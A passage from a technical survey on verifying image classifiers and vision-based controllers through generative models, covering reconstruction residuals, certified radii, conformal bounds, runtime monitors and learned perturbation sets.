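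Researchers have trained classifiers against both pixel and latent changes. *Interpolated Joint Space Adversarial Training for Robust and Generalizable Defenses* (2021) writes a change to the pixels as x + δ and a change to the latent code as G(z + λ). *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness* (2020) uses images whose latent surface is known exactly. Training against latent changes alone made the classifier more accurate and more robust to latent attacks, but pixel attacks could still break it. Training against both made it about as robust to pixel attacks as standard adversarial training does. These results come from tested attacks and are not proofs, but they show that a classifier can do well on a generator's surface and still fail on images just off it.

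Restricting d to common patterns of reconstruction error might reduce the computation needed to verify the thickened set. If 20 patterns accounted for most of the residual in a sample of photographs, the verifier would need only 20 extra inputs, one for the strength of each pattern. The certificate would still have to tolerate the rest of the residual, for instance through the bound m/L.

### Adding the anchor's own residual

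For an anchor image, the user knows the residual exactly before the proof begins. Let z₀ be the code found for the anchor x₀, and let r = x₀ − G(z₀). Then define

G′(z) = G(z) + r

At z₀ this gives G(z₀) + x₀ − G(z₀) = x₀, so the new generator reproduces the anchor exactly, even if the search for z₀ was poor. The verifier only has to add a constant to each colour value, so there are no extra inputs and the proof should take about as long as before. Some values may leave the permitted brightness range, but the user can clip them with a few more ReLUs. The construction follows from the definitions and does not come from a published verification method.

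In the two-pixel example with image a as the anchor, z₀ is 0.4 and r is (−0.2, 0.1). The new generator is G′(z) = (z − 0.2, 2z + 0.1), and the score on its images is 0.7 − z. The proof succeeds on the original region, from 0 to 0.5, because the score is at least 0.2 there. It fails on the extended region, up to 0.9, because the score reaches zero at z = 0.7, where the image is (0.5, 1.5). The real image left class A at this same point in the earlier example of a changing scene, and the certificate for the original generator missed that failure.

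The correction works perfectly here because the real image moves in the generator's direction and its residual stays constant. In a real scene, the missing detail usually changes with everything else. Suppose the generator leaves out an earring. The residual then contains an earring at fixed pixels, and G′ reproduces it correctly on the anchor. When the head turns, the ear moves but the added earring stays where it was, so the generated image is wrong both where the earring should be and where it still appears. If those two places don't overlap and the earring stands out equally in both, the squared error is twice what it would have been without the correction, and the Euclidean distance is 1.41 times as large.

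Other changes suit the correction better. If a face begins to smile, the background stays in place, so the correction for missing background detail remains accurate. Fog is an intermediate case because it fades details without moving them. If fog reduces a missing detail's contrast to a fraction a of the original, the error is a‖r‖ without the correction and (1 − a)‖r‖ with it. The correction therefore helps until the fog has removed half the contrast.

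To allow for such changes, the user can thicken the set by an amount that starts at zero and grows with distance from the anchor:

‖d‖ ≤ κ ‖z − z₀‖

Here κ is an assumed limit on how fast the residual changes as the code changes. In the two-pixel example, with κ = 0.5, the guarantee extends from the anchor's code of 0.4 up to about 0.57, compared with 0.7 if the residual never changed. The anchor alone does not determine the right value of κ, because that depends on images nobody has taken yet.

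### Reconstruction errors and certified radii

Whether any of these allowances is large enough depends on the size of real residuals. One of the autoencoders that Hanspal tested on 64 by 64 colour portraits has a root-mean-square error of 0.053 per pixel, on a brightness scale from −1 to 1. A colour portrait of this size has 64 × 64 × 3 = 12,288 values, and the Euclidean distance is the root-mean-square error times the square root of the number of values:

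0.053 × √12,288 ≈ 5.9

Certified radii are usually given for colour values between 0 and 1. Distances on that scale are half as large, so the comparable figure is 2.9. This assumes that the error is an average over all colour values. If it instead combines the three colours of each pixel into one error, the distance is 1.7. The reported error is also a mean over images, so some portraits will have larger residuals.

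Hu and colleagues report some of the best guaranteed results for images of this size. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes of everyday objects, their network classifies 45.5 percent of test images correctly. The answer is correct and provably stays the same within a radius of 0.14 for 35.0 percent of the images, and within 0.42 for 18.0 percent. A residual of 2.9 is about seven times the larger radius. To fit within 0.42, a reconstruction would need a typical error of about one brightness step out of 255. Rounding the colour values to whole steps typically moves an image by about 0.13, which is nearly the smaller radius.

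Larger radii are possible with randomised smoothing, which replaces the classifier with a vote. The program adds random noise of strength σ to the image thousands of times, runs the classifier on each noisy copy, and returns the most common answer. If the winning class gets a share p of the votes, its radius is

σ Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. For σ = 1 and p = 0.99, the radius is 2.33. The program can only estimate p, so the guarantee holds with high probability and not with certainty. With 10,000 noisy copies, even a unanimous vote supports a radius of no more than about 3.2 for σ = 1 at 99.9 percent confidence.

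*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) compares several such methods. The table lists results from the two papers alongside the residual a reconstruction would have if its error per colour value matched that of the portraits.

| Test images | Residual at the same error per value | Correct and certified | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 32 by 32 | 1.5 | 11% at radius 1.5 | Sun and colleagues |
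| Tiny ImageNet, 64 by 64 | 2.9 | 18% at radius 0.42 | Hu and colleagues |
| ImageNet, 224 by 224 | 10.3 | 22% at radius 1 | Hu and colleagues |
| ImageNet, 224 by 224 | 10.3 | 25% at radius 2 | Sun and colleagues |

Only the CIFAR-10 result certifies a radius as large as the residual, and only for about one image in nine. At a radius of 2.5, none of the methods that Sun and colleagues compare on CIFAR-10 certifies more than about 3 percent of images. The smoothed results also apply to the classifier's majority vote over noisy copies of an image, not to the original classifier. Because that vote has no explicit formula, the usual verifiers can't analyze it together with a generator.

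Certificates can tolerate more residual on simpler images. On handwritten digits, *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports an average certified radius of 2.886, which would allow a typical error of about 10 percent of the brightness range. A face classifier with two classes might also tolerate more than an object classifier with 200. Smaller images help too, because the same error per value would give a residual of only 0.3 on the 128-pixel aircraft images.

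Ordinary classifiers may still work on most photographs with a residual of 2.9, because the certified radius is for the worst possible direction and a residual rarely points that way. If the margin is roughly linear near the image, a residual in a random direction typically changes it by only L‖d‖/√n, where n is the number of colour values. For the portraits, √n is 111, so the typical change is 111 times smaller than the worst case. But multiplying the certified radius by 111 isn't justified, because real residuals are not random. They contain the details that the generator lost, and the classifier may rely on those details.

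The choice of norm can also change the comparison. An error of 0.053 on the wider scale is 6.8 brightness steps out of 255. If every colour value were off by this amount, the residual would fit inside a maximum-norm ball of radius 8/255, for which verifiers can prove robustness on some networks. But actual residuals tend to concentrate at edges and missing objects, where single pixels can be off by half the brightness range, which puts the residual far outside that ball.

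A user can also convert a guarantee from one norm to another. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) notes that Euclidean guarantees from smoothing, once converted, give some of the best results for the maximum norm. A Euclidean radius R guarantees a maximum-norm radius of R/√n, where n is the number of pixels times the number of colour channels. For a 64 by 64 colour image, a Euclidean radius of 0.42 becomes 0.0038, or about one brightness step, so conversion does not help with missing objects.

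A better norm would give more weight to the pixels the network relies on. The bound m/L works for any norm, as long as the residual and L use the same one. *Action-Guided Reachability* applies a similar idea when it trains generators. It covers small patches of each image, measures how much the controller's action changes, and penalises errors more heavily where the change is large. It also penalises any difference between the controller's actions on the real and generated images. In a task where a car must climb a hill, adding this second penalty made the images slightly worse by pixel distance, raising the mean squared error from 0.0023 to 0.0029, but cut the average error in the action from 0.248 to 0.018.

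## Measuring how many real images are covered, before and during use

A certificate that tolerates a residual of δ applies to a camera image only if the image lies within δ of G(C). The share of images that meet this condition depends on the camera, the scene and the generator, so it cannot be determined by proof. An engineer can estimate it from a sample of images before the system goes into use. During use, a monitor can check each new image and switch to a backup controller if the image fails the check.

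### The taxiing aircraft

Katz and colleagues studied a system that steers a Cessna 208B along a runway at 5 metres per second, using a camera on the right wing. A network takes each image and estimates the aircraft's state, which consists of two numbers. The crosstrack position p is the distance in metres from the centreline, and the heading error θ is the angle between the aircraft's nose and the runway. A fixed rule then sets the steering angle:

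φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ

Katz and colleagues wanted to prove that the aircraft never leaves the runway, whose edges are 10 metres from the centreline, and that the controller brings it close to the centre.

The images come from a flight simulator, X-Plane 11, which stands in for the real camera. The dataset contains 10,000 images from a single 200-metre stretch of runway, with p between −11 and 11 metres and θ between −30 and 30 degrees. A program cropped each image, converted it to greyscale and shrank it to 8 by 16 pixels, the controller's input size.

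The generator takes p, θ and two latent variables as inputs. The latent variables account for differences between images with the same state, which come mainly from the aircraft's distance along the runway, since this determines where the centreline dashes appear. Katz and colleagues began with a convolutional GAN, but most verifiers at the time required fully connected layers with ReLU activations. They therefore trained a smaller, fully connected ReLU network, with four hidden layers of 256 units each, to imitate the GAN's images.

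The proof joins this smaller generator to the controller and has four steps:

1. Divide the range of states into 128 by 128 cells, or 16,384 in total.
2. For each cell, have a verifier find the smallest and largest steering angles that the joined network gives for any state in the cell and any permitted latent values.
3. Use the equations of motion to list every cell that the aircraft could enter next.
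4. Follow these links from cell to cell.

If no chain of links leads from a cell off the runway, an aircraft that starts in that cell will stay on the runway. This holds for most starting states. The exceptions on the runway are states near the edge with the nose pointing outwards, probably because the aircraft has too little time to turn. For the other property, Katz and colleagues started from every position on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees. The set of cells the aircraft could occupy shrank to a small region near the centre and stopped changing after 16 seconds.

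Cai and colleagues later repeated this analysis with a method that loses less precision between steps, which shrank the final region from 661 cells to 240. A smaller region leaves more room to account for differences between camera images and generated ones, although neither study does so.

### Inversion by a verifier

Because the proof covers only generated images, Katz and colleagues also measured how well these represent the simulator's images. For each of the 10,000 training images, they computed the Euclidean distance to the nearest image the generator can produce for the recorded state. They solved this inversion problem with a verifier instead of gradient descent.

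The verifier takes a box of latent codes and computes a lower bound on the distance from the photograph to any image generated from that box. It also records the smallest distance found so far and the code that produced it. If a box's lower bound is larger than that distance, no code in the box can do better, so the verifier discards the box. Otherwise it splits the box in two and computes a bound for each half. It stops when the smallest distance found is within a set tolerance of the lowest remaining bound.

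The generator with p = max(z, 0) and q = max(−z, 0) produces images that form an L. For the photograph with p = 0.6 and q = 0.2, gradient descent from a negative starting code stopped at a residual of 0.6. A verifier would split the codes at zero. For negative codes, p is always zero, so the residual is at least 0.6. For positive codes, q is always zero, so the residual is at least 0.2, and the code 0.6 achieves this. The verifier can therefore discard all the negative codes and conclude that 0.2 is the smallest possible residual.

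Unlike gradient descent, the verifier's search separates representation error from search error, because if it returns a large distance, the generator cannot produce a close match. But the search would rarely finish for a generator with hundreds of latent variables.

Katz and colleagues use the distances to calculate what they call recall, the share of training images that lie within a chosen distance r of a generated image. They used it to compare their generator, a small network trained to imitate a GAN, with another small network trained directly as a GAN. The distances were clearly larger for the directly trained network, which seemed to produce only views of the runway between two dashes of the centreline. This is mode collapse, a common failure in which a GAN learns to produce only a few kinds of image. In that network's worst case, a large part of a dash was missing, whereas the imitating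 network's worst image only had an edge line at a slightly wrong angle.

A verifier would not have revealed the mode collapse. A proof about the collapsed generator would have been just as valid, and it might have been easier because the images were less varied.

Katz and colleagues also used the measure when setting the certified region. In training, each latent variable ranged from −1 to 1, but the first verification results showed that codes near those limits often produced images with artefacts. They therefore restricted both variables to between −0.8 and 0.8, which removed 36 percent of the latent square. Shrinking the region can only increase the distance from a photograph to G(C), so they checked recall again and found no significant loss.

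Recall measures whether the generator can produce the real images, and does not penalize it for also producing unrealistic ones. This suits a safety proof, because the extra images can make a property that holds for real images harder to prove, or false on the generated set, but they cannot invalidate a successful proof.

The main limitation is that the safety proof never uses the distances, though step 2 could. If the steering angle changes by at most L per unit of image distance, widening each range of angles by Lρ at both ends would cover every image within ρ of a generated one. The rest of the proof would proceed as before, with more links between cells. Katz and colleagues leave combining generated variation with pixel noise to future work.

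The distances also come from training images, which a generator may reproduce better than new ones. Akinwande and colleagues tested the same small generator on simulated frames outside the training data and found a root-mean-square error of 0.041 per pixel. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, this gives a typical distance of 0.46 over 128 pixels, compared with a distance of 1 for changing one pixel from black to white. Their own world model, with about the same number of parameters, reduces the error to 0.032.

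The errors are much larger for the braking system of Cai and colleagues. Akinwande and colleagues report an error of 0.186 per pixel for the system's greyscale GAN, or a distance of about 6 over 1,024 pixels. They observe that the GAN reproduces the average brightness but loses the structure of the scene. Cai and colleagues also restricted each of the four latent variables to within 0.01 of zero. If training drew these variables from a standard normal distribution, only about one code in 250 million would fall in that range. Akinwande and colleagues have since reached a verdict on every starting condition for this GAN, but this does not reduce the difference between the generated images and the camera's.

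### From a sample of residuals to an error rate

A list of distances describes only the images in the sample. Conformal prediction turns such a list into a statement about the next image, without assuming that the residuals follow any particular distribution. The procedure has three steps:

1. Fix the generator, the region C, the search method and the norm.
2. Collect n new images, search C for a code for each, and record the residuals. If a search finds no code in C, record an infinite residual.
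3. Sort the residuals and let ρ be the one with rank ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where α is the acceptable error rate and the brackets mean rounding up.

With 999 images and an error rate of 1 percent, the rank is 1,000 × 0.99 = 990, so ρ is the 990th smallest residual. The residual of a new image from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds ρ only if it takes one of the last ten, so the probability is 1 percent. With fewer than 99 images, the formula gives a rank larger than the number of images. For this case, *Bridging Dimensions* (Geng, Baldauf and colleagues, 2023) adds an infinite value to the list, so a sample that is too small gives no finite bound.

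The 1 percent is an average over all possible samples. *Differentiable Optimization Layered Safety-Critical Control for Risk-Aware Navigation via Conformal Prediction* (2026), which uses the method to enlarge the obstacle regions that a robot detects, warns that a small sample can make the actual rate differ from the nominal rate. With 999 images, about one sample in 20 would give a ρ exceeded by more than 1.6 percent of future images. Choosing a higher rank can provide a guarantee for the sample in hand. Taking the 995th smallest residual as ρ gives at least 95 percent confidence that no more than 1 percent of future images exceed it.

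In many cases ρ is fixed in advance, because the proof tolerates only a certain radius. The user can then count how many residuals in a new sample exceed it. If a share q of all images exceed ρ, the probability that none of n independent images does so is

(1 − q)ⁿ

For n = 10,000, this probability falls to 5 percent at q = 0.0003. If none of the 10,000 residuals exceeds ρ, the user can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is at most about 0.03 percent. The same bound holds if ρ is the largest residual in the sample, provided nobody removed images with large residuals beforehand.

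Both calculations work even with an imperfect search method, because they use the residuals that the method actually returns. A poor search makes ρ larger or causes more images to exceed it. But the results apply only if the deployed system uses the same method. For example, they do not carry over if each sample image received a minute of optimisation and the deployed system uses a fast encoder.

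The images must also come from the conditions in which the system will operate. A sample from dry summer days does not bound the error rate on a wet night. The error rate is an average over all images, so the failures may be concentrated in one kind of scene. If 1 percent of a car's images contain a pedestrian close ahead, a generator that fails on every one of them could still meet a 1 percent target. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) reduces this problem by giving different error bounds for different states of the system. It bounds the error in the perception network's estimates, such as position, so it needs no image generator.

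In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025), Peper, Miao and colleagues address a change of environment, and model the perception network's errors instead of its images. From recorded runs they estimate a range for the probability of each error, then prove an upper bound on the chance of an unsafe run that holds for every set of probabilities within those ranges. When the system moves to a new environment, they collect new runs and calculate how likely the new probabilities are to lie within the old ranges. The result has two parts, for instance 90 percent confidence that the model still applies and, if it does, at least a 95 percent chance of a safe run. A generator-based certificate could use the same form, with residuals in place of perception errors.

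### Thirty frames a second

An error rate that looks small for a set of photographs can produce frequent errors in video. At 30 frames a second, a camera takes 1,800 frames a minute, so at a 1 percent error rate, 18 of them would on average have a residual above ρ. At 0.03 percent, there would still be about one every two minutes.

A closed-loop proof requires every image in a run to be close to a generated one. ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, point out that the controller in the taxiing study updates its steering only once a second, so the 16 seconds it needs to reach the centre involve about 16 images. If each image independently had a 99 percent chance of being close enough, there would be an 85 percent chance that all 16 were. At 30 images a second, the run would involve 480 images, and the chance would be under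 1 percent.

Both figures are unreliable, though, because the frames of a video are not independent. The 18 bad frames might all come in a row while the aircraft passes an unusual marking, and the next ten minutes might have none. A sample of 10,000 consecutive frames is less than six minutes of video, perhaps from a single street, so it does not justify a bound of 0.03 percent. Dependence does not affect the proof itself, because the verifier allows the latent values to change in any way from one step to the next.

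One remedy is to treat a whole run as a single observation and record the largest residual in it. The bound then applies to the next run, and the frames within a run can depend on one another in any way. But collecting a run takes much more work than collecting a frame. If all the frames stay within ρ in 100 independent runs, we can say with 95 percent confidence that at most 3 percent of runs contain a frame whose residual exceeds ρ. Lowering that limit to 1 percent takes 299 such runs.

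### Comparing trajectories instead of images

A few studies that combine closed-loop verification with conformal prediction sample whole runs in this way, but compare the system's motion instead of its images. In *Bridging Dimensions*, Geng, Baldauf and colleagues replace the image-based controller with simpler controllers that receive the state directly. They avoid image generators because nobody can guarantee a GAN's accuracy or its relation to reality, which they call "a major falsifiable assumption". They run both kinds of controller from the same random starting states and use conformal prediction to bound the difference in either trajectories or control actions. They then enlarge the verified sets of states by that bound.

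Geng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic World Models for Verification of Closed-loop Vision-based Systems*, apply the same idea to a generator that takes the physical state, with no latent variables, and produces images of 96 by 96 pixels. For each sampled starting state, they run the system once with the original camera, which is itself simulated, and once with the generator. At each of 20 time steps, they add up the differences between the two trajectories in all the state variables, and they record the largest total. The conformal bound is a value that this total stays below for 95 percent of random starts.

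They tested three standard control tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, driving a weak car up a hill, and swinging a pendulum upright. For each task, they divided the starting states into thousands of cells and tried to prove that the system reaches its goal from each cell. The table lists their conformal bounds for a conditional GAN and for their own generator. It then lists the recall of the verification with their generator, before and after they enlarged the final set of states by the bound.

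| Task | Bound, conditional GAN | Bound, state-only generator | Recall before enlarging | Recall after enlarging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 1.472 | 0.093 | 0.85 | 0.13 |
| Car on a hill | 0.054 | 0.022 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Pendulum | 0.358 | 0.049 | 0.93 | 0.65 |

Recall here refers to cells, not images. Geng, Zhou and colleagues describe it inconsistently, but the figures for their own generator make sense if recall is the share of successful cells that the verifier confirms.

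Much of the loss comes from how small the goals are relative to the allowance. The pole must end within 12 degrees of vertical, or 0.209 radians. After an allowance of 0.093 on each side, the verifier must prove that the pole ends within 0.116 radians, a little over half the original range. With the GAN's bound of 1.472, the allowance is larger than the goal, so no cell could pass. The same is true of the GAN on the pendulum, whose goal extends only 0.15 radians to each side. For the car, the allowance moves the finishing line by 0.022, and few cells are lost.

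This approach avoids inversion because it needs no latent code for any image, and it counts an image error only if the error changes how the system moves. It also handles dependent frames correctly, since each observation is a whole run. But the 95 percent refers to a random start from the whole set of starting states, and Geng, Zhou and colleagues report a single bound for each task. In the pole task, the verifier confirms at most 13 percent of all cells after the allowance. If the 5 percent of bad starts all fell within those cells, more than a third of the starts there could fail. In their tests, however, every cell that the verifier confirmed also succeeded in 100 simulated runs.

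Anyone who can run the original system from random starts can test it without a generator or a verifier, by counting how often it reaches the goal. If 59 runs in a row succeed, the success rate is at least 95 percent, with 95 percent confidence. The advantage of bounding trajectories is that the same bound also applies to other goals and other sets of starting states within the sampled range, without new runs. A guarantee for every image would be a larger advantage. *Action-Guided Reachability*, the later version of the work, presents its certificates as valid only for the system with the generator and leaves a statistical bound on the difference in trajectories for future work.

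*Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) uses statistics for a different purpose, to make verification computationally feasible. It samples starting states and verifies each one for all latent values of a conditional GAN, so the resulting probability is over starting states. The guarantee does not cover the difference between the GAN's images and the camera's.

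### Checking each image as it arrives

Instead of relying on an error rate, a system can check every image before it acts on it. A monitor of this kind would use an encoder and the generator:

1. Compute a code z for the new image x.
2. Generate G(z) and measure the residual.
3. If z is in C and the residual is at most δ, use the output of f. Otherwise switch to the backup controller.

The guarantee holds only if δ is a radius that the proof covers, either through the margin or through a thickened set. A conformal bound ρ cannot replace δ, because it describes which residuals are usual for the camera, and a usual residual may still be large enough to change the answer. For colour portraits, typical residuals were several times larger than the certified radii, so a monitor with its threshold at ρ would accept nearly all portraits, most of them without a proof.

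With a proven δ, the check is sound even if the encoder is poor. Adding more tests cannot make it unsound, because they can only send more images to the backup controller. However, the check cannot establish that the image shows what the code describes.

A certificate can cover a foreign image and still allow a false output. For example, a generator of road scenes might closely match a photograph of a grey wall, because both consist mostly of smooth grey areas. The wall might even have a smaller residual than a sharp photograph of a busy road, because it has less detail for the generator to get wrong. If the residual is below δ, the certificate correctly implies that f gives the output proved for that region, such as "clear road ahead". A better verifier would not prevent this error, because the proof is correct and the specification allows an output that is false for a wall.

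Small objects cause the same kind of failure. Take the runway images with their typical residual of 0.46, and let a vehicle on the runway brighten one pixel by 0.3 that the generator would otherwise match exactly. The residual becomes

√(0.46² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.55

A monitor with a threshold of 0.6 accepts both images. If the proof holds for errors up to 0.6, the steering angle stays within its proved range and the aircraft stays on the runway, as certified. But the aircraft's state in this study has no variable for obstacles, so the certificate does not cover whether the runway is clear. Also testing the largest single-pixel error would help here, since 0.3 is about seven times the typical pixel error. It would help less with larger images, where ordinary errors at edges can be just as big.

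Closed-loop certificates have a further problem, and this one affects soundness. The taxiing proof assumes that when the aircraft is in state s, the camera image is one the generator produces for s. Katz and colleagues could test this because the simulator recorded the state. A monitor in the aircraft has no such record, since the camera is there to estimate the state. If the monitor searches over states as well as latent variables, it may find an excellent match for the wrong position. The image then passes, and the proof allows the controller's output for that position but perhaps not for the true one, so the proof's reasoning from cell to cell no longer holds. An independent measurement, such as one from satellite navigation, would restore it if the monitor searched only the states consistent with that measurement and the proof allowed for the remaining uncertainty.

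The latent variables raise a similar difficulty, since a box of arbitrary numbers doesn't correspond to any particular weather or time of day. The world model of Akinwande and colleagues uses latent variables with a physical meaning, such as lighting, so a light sensor could confirm part of the claim that the code lies in C without any inversion, though the residual would still need a separate check.

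### Delays and false alarms

The braking controller of Cai and colleagues acts 20 times a second, which leaves 50 milliseconds per image. That is enough time for a fast encoder but not for a full search. A monitor could also start from the previous frame's code and refine it in a few steps, because successive frames are usually similar. If time runs out, it can use the best code found so far, because a poor code in C can cause an unnecessary alarm but never makes the monitor wrongly accept an image.

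This holds only if the controller waits for the result. At 30 metres per second, the highest speed in the braking problem, a car travels 1.5 metres in 50 milliseconds. If the controller acts on an image before checking it, the car will already have moved in response to an image that might fail the check.

The closed-loop proof also has to cover the backup controller, because the taxiing proof assumes that the network steers at every step. If another controller takes over for a second and then hands back control, the aircraft may be in a cell that the original analysis did not include. One could add the backup's possible actions to the range of steering angles for each cell and recompute the links. With 18 alarms a minute, a backup that stops the aircraft would make the system useless, so the coverage measured beforehand largely determines whether a monitor is practical.

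*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) gives some evidence of how often a safety monitor blocks harmless actions, using a robot that pours from a bottle. The monitor uses a learned model to predict the probability of a spill and switches to a fallback if that probability is too high. The researchers set the threshold using 50 runs that had ended in a spill, aiming to accept at most 12 percent of such runs. They also tested the robot with an empty bottle, which cannot spill. The monitor that relied on an ordinary camera allowed 18 percent of these harmless pours, while a version with additional sensing allowed 60 percent.

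This monitor does not measure a residual, but its calibration is relevant to one that does. A sample of normal images can bound how often a residual monitor raises a false alarm, but not how often it accepts an image it should reject. Bounding the second rate requires a sample of images that should fail, and the bound applies only to failures like those in the sample. Fifty spills are a reasonable sample of spills, but nobody can collect a representative sample of everything unexpected that might appear on a road.

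*How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin, 2025) also calibrates predictions instead of residuals. Its method encodes a sequence of images with a variational autoencoder, forecasts the next latent codes and estimates the chance that the system will remain safe. The forecast can warn of danger several steps ahead, whereas a residual becomes large only after the unfamiliar image arrives. The method provides a calibrated probability but does not extend a latent-space certificate to the image.

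### Images made to mislead the monitor

The statistical bounds do not apply to images that an attacker has altered, because those images do not come from the same distribution as the sample. How an attack affects a monitor depends on what the monitor checks.

An attacker can defeat a check that tests only whether the code is in C, even without misleading the encoder. Such a check is unsound because, as in the two-pixel example, a change at right angles to the generator's surface can alter the classifier's answer while the best code stays in the certified region.

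If the monitor also requires a residual within the proven δ, the attack cannot change f's output to a forbidden one. Any image that passes lies within δ of G(C), and the proof covers all such images, including those an attacker designs. A threshold based only on statistics does not give this protection, because an attacker can search for a misclassified image anywhere within ρ of the generated set.

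Condessa and Kolter (2020), in *Provably robust deep generative models*, distinguish two attacks on variational autoencoders. One makes a small change to a normal image so that the model rates it as improbable, which causes a false alarm in a monitor that uses this rating. The other changes a foreign image so that the model rates it as probable, which causes the monitor to accept it falsely.

They train an autoencoder with a guarantee against the attack on normal images. The rating combines the reconstruction error with a penalty for unusual codes. They compute the range of values each encoder and decoder layer can take across all images within a small maximum-norm distance of the original, then use these ranges to calculate a lower bound on the rating. Training raises this bound. The resulting models resist stronger attacks, but they give lower ratings to unaltered images.

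For a monitor, this guarantee would prevent an attacker from triggering the backup controller with small changes to ordinary images. It does not limit false acceptances. Condessa and Kolter leave attacks that cause them to future work because it is hard to describe the set of all images that do not belong. A proven δ limits how much a false acceptance can affect f's output, but an attacker who holds up a large printed photograph of an empty road can still get a correct certificate for an image that misrepresents the scene.

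## Generators that take the real image as an input

A generator can also take the photograph itself as input, along with a latent code. It computes G(x, z), where x is the photograph and z describes only a change to it, such as fog or different lighting. The code doesn't have to describe the scene itself, because the generator gets that from x. The proof can therefore start from the real photograph, without a search for a code that reproduces it.

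A simple formula for fog shows how this works. Let brightness run from 0 to 1, let the fog have a brightness of 0.6, and apply this to every pixel:

G(x, z) = (1 − z) x + 0.6 z

At z = 0 the output is the original photograph. As z grows, the whole image fades evenly towards grey, but real fog hides distant objects more than near ones. If a photograph has a near pixel of 0.2 and a distant pixel of 0.9, and real fog removes 10 percent of the contrast from the first and 50 percent from the second, the foggy photograph is (0.24, 0.75). The generator's closest output is (0.298, 0.827), at z = 0.244, which leaves a residual of 0.096.

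Two errors therefore remain. The first is the distance from x to the nearest image G(x, z), which is zero for this formula but may not be for a trained network. This error matters less because anyone can run f on x directly. The second is the distance from each real variation of x to the nearest image that a permitted z produces. This distance determines whether a certificate about fog applies to the foggy photograph.

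### Learned perturbation sets

Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning*, train such generators on pairs of images, each made up of an original x and a real variation x̃ of it. The learned perturbation set of x is

S(x) = { G(x, z) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε }

where ε is now a radius in latent space. A proof over S(x) is relevant to x̃ only if S(x) contains something close to x̃. Wong and Kolter call this the necessary subset property. S(x) has the property for the pair (x, x̃), with approximation error at most δ, if some image x′ in S(x) satisfies d(x′, x̃) < δ. Here d is a measure of distance, such as the mean squared error. This is premise 2′ with S(x) in place of G(C).

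Their model is a conditional variational autoencoder with three networks. The encoder takes both x and x̃ and returns the mean and spread of a distribution over codes. The prior network takes only x and returns a mean μ(x) and a spread σ(x) for the codes of likely variations of x. The generator turns x and a code into an image. Training rewards accurate reconstructions of x̃ and penalises differences between the encoder's distribution and the prior network's. The permitted codes form a ball around μ(x), with distances measured in units of σ(x).

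### The theorem and its proof

Wong and Kolter prove that good values of the training objective imply the necessary subset property. Suppose that, for a given pair, training has reached

E[log p(x̃ | x, z)] ≥ R
KL ≤ ½ (K₁ + … + Kₖ)

The first line averages, over the encoder's codes, the log-probability that the model assigns to x̃, so a higher R means better reconstructions. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the encoder's distribution is from the prior network's. There are k latent dimensions, and ½Kᵢ bounds the divergence in dimension i. Let m be the number of colour values in the image, choose any α between 0 and 1, and let r be the radius of the ball that contains a share 1 − α of a k-dimensional standard normal distribution. Then some code z satisfies

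‖(z − μ(x)) / σ(x)‖ ≤ ε and ‖G(x, z) − x̃‖² ≤ δ

with

ε = B r + √(K₁ + … + Kₖ)
δ = −(2R + m log 2π) / (1 − α)

B bounds the ratio of the encoder's spread to the prior network's in every dimension. B² is the larger solution t of t − log t = 1 + K, where K is the largest Kᵢ. Because δ bounds the squared distance, the residual is at most √δ.

The proof has three steps:

1. The model treats pixel errors as normal with variance 1, so log p(x̃ | x, z) equals −½‖G(x, z) − x̃‖² − ½ m log 2π. The condition on R therefore bounds the average squared distance over the encoder's codes by −(2R + m log 2π), which is (1 − α)δ.
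2. A share 1 − α of the encoder's codes lie within r of its mean, in units of its spread. If all of these had a squared distance above δ, they alone would push the average above (1 − α)δ. So at least one of them has a squared distance of at most δ.
3. This code is close to the encoder's mean, but the permitted ball surrounds the prior network's mean. The condition on KL bounds the distance between the two means by √(K₁ + … + Kₖ) and the ratio of the spreads by B. Adding the two distances gives ε.

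The appendix states the KL condition without the factor ½, but the third step needs it.

The theorem proves that a suitable code exists but doesn't identify it. It also applies only to pairs that meet both conditions, and checking those conditions requires x̃. Anyone who has x̃ can search for a close match directly, so the theorem is more useful as a reason to train this way than as a test of a particular image. Meeting the conditions on average doesn't guarantee that every pair meets them. If the squared error averages 0.01, it could still be 0.1 or more for up to a tenth of the pairs.

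As R approaches −½ m log 2π and every Kᵢ approaches zero, δ approaches zero and ε approaches r. Wong and Kolter warn in a footnote that variational autoencoders generally keep a gap that may make these limits unattainable. If a photograph has two different variations, the limits can't be reached for both. When every Kᵢ is zero, the encoder returns the same distribution for either variation, so the generator can't reproduce both from it.

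Wong and Kolter's results on transformed handwritten digits show how large ε can get. The average divergence is 22.2 and the code has 128 dimensions. If the divergence is the same in every dimension and α is 0.5, then r is 11.3, B is 1.44 and the square root is 6.7, which makes ε about 23. An uneven divergence would make B larger. The set they tested has a radius of only 14, so the theorem gives no useful bound for it. They instead chose the smallest radius that contained the encoder's mean code for every pair in a validation set.

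The theorem also does not exclude unrealistic images from S(x). Wong and Kolter describe an error function with a narrow spike, where the average error can approach zero while the peak grows without limit. Training controls the average, but a verifier has to prove the property for every code in the ball, including those in the spike.

### Approximation and reconstruction errors

Wong and Kolter tested three kinds of variation: digits that were rotated, rescaled and shifted; CIFAR-10 images with 12 corruptions such as blur, fog and JPEG compression; and scenes under different lighting. All errors in the table are mean squared errors on test images.

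| Variation | Radius | Approximation error, encoder's code | Approximation error, after gradient search | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformed digits | 14 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| CIFAR-10 corruptions | 28 | 0.005 | 0.006 | 0.001 |
| Lighting | 17 | 0.019 | 0.006 | 0.004 |

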